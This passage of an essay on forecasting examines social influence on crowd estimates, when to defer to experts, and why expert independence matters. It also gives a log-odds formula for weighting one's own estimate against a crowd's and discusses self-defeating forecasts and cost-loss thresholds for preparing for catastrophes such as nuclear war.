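Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people can see others' numbers but not their reasons. In Zurich, 144 students in groups of 12 answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers. After each round, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's answers on another two, and nothing about others' answers on the remaining two.

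When students saw each other's answers, their estimates became much more alike, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also lay nearer the edge of the group's range. To include the true value, a range built outward from the middle estimate had to cover about one more person on each side than when students worked alone. Yet the students who saw others' answers became more confident than those who did not. A government that consulted experts who had seen each other's answers could easily mistake their close, confident agreement for knowledge.

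The averages that students saw were often misleading. The true number of assaults was 9,272, but a few huge guesses raised the mean of the first answers to 135,051. Their geometric mean was 6,039. Because the typical guess was too low, the inflated mean pulled people in the right direction. Lorenz and colleagues think this explains why the group's error fell slightly when students saw the average. On a question where most people started too high, the same feedback would probably have increased the error.

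The effects were weaker on easier questions, and none of the questions involved a small probability. The students also could not explain their answers, whereas the Good Judgment Project's teams shared evidence and became more accurate. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models people as particles that pull on one another, concludes that whether social influence helps or harms a group depends on how varied and how accurate the group is at the start.

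People who do not defer to the majority can be especially valuable when a danger is new. Yang and Sandberg give the examples of Clair Patterson, who built a network of people concerned about lead in the environment, and the atmospheric scientists who documented the loss of ozone. If these people had deferred to the prevailing view, others would have had no better view to adopt later. Yang and Sandberg also mention a proposal to reward forecasters for being right when the majority is wrong, which would give people a reason to look for what the majority has missed.

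### A number without its reasons

People who defer can also lose something themselves, but the philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that nobody can avoid deferring and that it is often the rational choice. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. If physicists have to trust each other this much, a layperson who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder beliefs.

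Hardwig's argument requires a chain of people relying on one another to end with somebody who has the evidence, and this condition is hard to meet for rare catastrophes. In particle physics, the chain ends with people who have the measurements. For nuclear war, a reader might rely on a forecasting site whose users rely on an expert survey, and the experts might have started from a figure in a book. If the book's author had consulted the forecasting site, the chain would be circular.

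Hardwig also accepts that laypeople can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, dishonest or under pressure from colleagues. These problems matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can check the argument itself. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend judgement or, if they can't, to accept that they aren't choosing on rational grounds. This advice is little help to someone who has to plan for a risk that specialists put at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%.

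Someone who has only the number also struggles to update it. Matheson, in *Why Think for Yourself?*, imagines Bill, who believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. Bill then hears that certain studies were seriously flawed. He doesn't know whether his source relied on them, so he can't tell whether to change his mind. Similarly, a reader who has adopted a 1% forecast of nuclear war and then learns that a country has moved its warheads can't tell whether the forecasters already knew. The reader therefore risks counting the news twice by raising the estimate, or ignoring it by leaving the estimate alone.

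People also can't tell from the number what to watch for. A 1% risk that comes mostly from false alarms in warning systems calls for different precautions from one that comes mostly from a dispute over Taiwan.

These are good reasons to look beyond the number, but they don't show that a reader should reject it. Matheson points out that a person can rely on experts for the answer and still think the question through. Even someone who can't follow the evidence to a conclusion may learn the main arguments and what would settle them. A reader can therefore adopt a forecast of 1%, read the forecasters' reasons, and list events that would make them look for a new forecast.

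### Two estimates instead of one

A patient who asks for a second opinion wants the second doctor's own judgement of the symptoms. If the second doctor defers to the first, the patient learns nothing new, even if deferring makes the second doctor more likely to be right. The philosopher Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, uses this example to distinguish what experts believe, which should take account of their colleagues' views, from what they report when someone consults them.

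Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and two doctors are each right two times in three. If they work separately and both say that the patient is ill, the chance that they are right is 80%. If the second copied the first, the chance is only 67%.

Dellsén offers a general proof that agreement among experts is more reliable when they decide more independently. The proof assumes that a more independent group and a less independent one are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that people who copy each other agree more often, so this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false hypotheses. If the groups are instead equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is false, the less independent group's agreement is more reliable.

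The doctors' case does not depend on the disputed assumption. If the patient is ill, copying raises the chance that both doctors correctly diagnose the disease from 4/9 to 6/9. If the patient is healthy, it raises the chance that both wrongly diagnose the disease from 1/9 to 3/9. Copying therefore makes correct agreement 1.5 times as likely but false agreement three times as likely. Wright gives a different reason why experts should decide independently, which is that they can then raise a wider range of criticisms before the group accepts a claim.

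In a later paper, Dellsén limits the value of independence to people whom others might consult. A reader who tells nobody their estimate has no duty to form it independently. But anyone who answers surveys, posts on a forecasting site or writes about a risk is adding to other people's evidence.

Such people can avoid most of the problem by publishing both estimates that Lewis suggests keeping. They write down an independent estimate, with their reasons, before looking at anyone else's, and a final one after reading the aggregated forecast and the arguments for it. An organiser combining many views should use the independent estimates, while each person should act on their final one. In the Delphi method, a similar approach that Paal describes, participants give anonymous estimates with reasons, read each other's reasons and revise, usually over a few rounds. The method's results have been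 mixed, though its supporters blame the failures on poor implementation.

People who follow the news closely may find it hard to give an independent estimate, because they cannot forget the forecasts they have already seen. They may do better at estimating parts of the question for which they have not seen a forecast, such as the chance that a particular crisis would lead to a nuclear alert.

### How much weight to give your own estimate

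Once you have an independent estimate and an aggregated forecast, you can combine them with a weighted average of their log odds. If w is the weight on your own estimate, then

final log odds = w × (your log odds) + (1 − w) × (the crowd's log odds).

Let σ₁ be the typical size of your error in log odds, σ₂ the typical size of the crowd's, and ρ the correlation between the two. If neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, the average squared error of the combination is

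w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

This is smallest when

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If your typical error is twice the crowd's and the errors are unrelated, w is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. The table shows the final estimate for someone who thinks the risk is 5% when the crowd says 0.5%.

| Your typical error | Unrelated errors | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the crowd's | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
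| Twice the crowd's | 0.80% | 0.67% | 0.50% |
| Three times the crowd's | 0.63% | 0.54% | 0.42% |

When your error is twice the crowd's and the correlation is 0.5, your estimate gets no weight, because your error amounts to the crowd's error plus some unrelated mistakes of your own, so your estimate adds only noise. In the bottom right-hand cell, the weight is slightly negative because you tend to exaggerate the crowd's mistakes. An estimate well above the crowd's then suggests that the crowd is also too high. Few people know their own errors well enough to rely on this, so treating a negative weight as zero is safer.

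Epistemic modesty, which gives you one vote among many, is a special case of the formula. If 41 forecasters are each as accurate as you and all the errors are unrelated, the crowd's typical error is yours divided by √41, and w is 1/42. Real forecasters share some errors, which makes their average less accurate, so your equally good estimate deserves more weight than 1/42 if you don't share those errors too.

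Even the best weight improves on the crowd's estimate only modestly. When w is 0.2 and the errors are unrelated, the combined estimate's typical error is about a tenth smaller than the crowd's. Any weight between 0 and 0.4 reduces the error, but weighting the two estimates equally makes it 12% larger than the crowd's. If you are unsure of the right weight, one that is too low is therefore better than one that is much too high.

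The formula also shows why people should pass on their independent estimates. Suppose you move from 5% to 0.8% and tell a friend only the 0.8%. The friend mistakes it for your independent estimate and combines it with the crowd's 0.5%, again giving yours a weight of 0.2. The friend ends up at 0.55% because your evidence has been heavily discounted twice.

### Where the error sizes could come from

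The best source is a record of your own forecasts, made before you looked at the crowd's, on questions that now have answers. You can't observe your error in log odds directly, because each event either happened or didn't, but you can try different values of w on the old questions and see which would have given the best logarithmic score. This gives you w without separate figures for σ₁, σ₂ and ρ.

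Estimating the weight w takes many questions, especially if the events are rare. If your log odds typically differ from the crowd's by 1, estimating w with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100/(p(1 − p)) questions, where p is the probability of each event. That is about 480 questions for events with a 30% chance and about 10,000 for events with a 1% chance. In practice, people would have to estimate the weight from ordinary political questions and assume that it also applies to questions about nuclear war.

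Disagreement between forecasters is another rough guide to the size of their errors. In the XPT, experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%, a gap of 1.84 in log odds. If both groups were unbiased and had unrelated errors of the same size, the best estimate of each group's error would be 1.84/√2, or about 1.3, which is a factor of about 3.7 in the odds. The true error is probably larger, because mistakes that both groups made don't widen the gap.

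You can test yourself similarly by answering the same question again months later, without looking at your notes. If you said 5% in January and 0.2% in June, with no important news in between, the same calculation puts your typical error at 2.3, or a factor of ten. Compared with a crowd's error of 1.3, that would justify a weight of about 0.24 for your own estimate if the errors were unrelated. But this test doesn't detect mistakes that you repeat, so 0.24 is probably too high.

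The correlation is the hardest of the three to judge. If someone learned about nuclear war from the same articles as the forecasters, they probably share many of the forecasters' mistakes, and their estimate may deserve no weight. A person who has worked with early-warning radars may have evidence the forecasters lack, even if their overall estimate is less accurate than the crowd's.

### Forecasts that undo themselves

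A forecast that many people adopt can change the event it describes. Lorenz and colleagues mention that gloomy climate forecasts may lead governments to act and that election polls may change a party's popularity.

Suppose the chance of a war is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough diplomacy to lower the risk by half a point. If forecasters publish 20%, the risk falls to 10% and their figure is too high. If they publish 10%, the risk falls only to 15% and their figure is too low. The only forecast that stays correct after people read it is 13.3%. If people deferred more and each point lowered the risk by a full point, the correct forecast would be 10%.

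Sometimes no published forecast can be right. For example, a government might act only if the forecast is at least 10%, and its action might cut the risk from 20% to 2%. Any forecast of 10% or more would then reduce the risk to 2%, and any lower forecast would leave it at 20%.

Forecasters can avoid this by publishing two conditional probabilities, 20% if the government does nothing and 2% if it acts. These stay correct whatever the government decides, and they show how much its action would achieve. A single figure also puts a forecaster who gives a useful warning at a disadvantage, because scoring rules based only on the outcome give no credit for helping to prevent a disaster. If a forecast of 20% leads the government to prevent the war, its Brier score is 0.04, which is worse than the 0.0004 for a rival's forecast of 2%. Similarly, a market can reward a trader who helps to cause a disaster.

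Conversely, a low forecast may raise the risk if officials read it as permission to relax. This becomes more likely as more people defer to the same forecast.

### When the exact number does not matter

The threshold for acting on COVID-19 was the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent, and the same formula works for any catastrophe. Readers can compare the threshold with each estimate they find plausible, and need to combine the estimates only if some are above the threshold and others below.

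Suppose masks and stored food cost a household $50 a year and would prevent a loss it values at $50,000. The purchase is worthwhile if the annual risk exceeds 0.1%. If the crowd estimates that risk at 0.5% and the household estimates it at 5%, both estimates are above the threshold, so the household can decide to buy without settling which is right or how much weight to give each.

However, if moving away from a likely target costs $20,000 a year and would prevent a loss that the household values at $2 million, moving is worthwhile only if the annual chance of that loss is above 1%. The household should therefore move only if it trusts its own estimate, which is above 1%, over the crowd's lower one, which is not.

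The method of combining the estimates matters here too. Averaging the log odds of the household's 5% and the crowd's 0.5%, with a weight of 0.2 on the household's, gives 0.8%, which is a reason to stay. This method treats both figures as noisy estimates of the same risk. If the household instead thinks there is a 20% chance that its own figure is exactly right and an 80% chance that the crowd's is, it should average the probabilities with those weights. That gives 1.4%, which is a reason to move.

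A mistake near the threshold costs fairly little. If the true risk is 0.8% and the household moves, it spends $20,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $16,000, so it wastes $4,000. A large error costs much more. If the true risk is 5% and the household stays, it saves $20,000 but accepts an expected loss of $100,000, which leaves it $80,000 worse off on average.

Paal notes that forecasting methods are worth using only if they improve decisions or bring some other benefit, and that the tournaments did not measure the resources the methods required. The household buying masks would waste a week if it spent one refining its estimate. The week might be well spent for the household thinking of moving, though it could also look for a cheaper option.

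One such option is a plan to leave if certain warning signs appear. If the plan costs $500 a year and would work half the time, it would prevent an average loss of $1 million if the catastrophe happened, so its threshold is 0.05%. The plan is worthwhile on every estimate here, but the household needs the forecasters' reasons as well as their estimate to know which signs to watch for.
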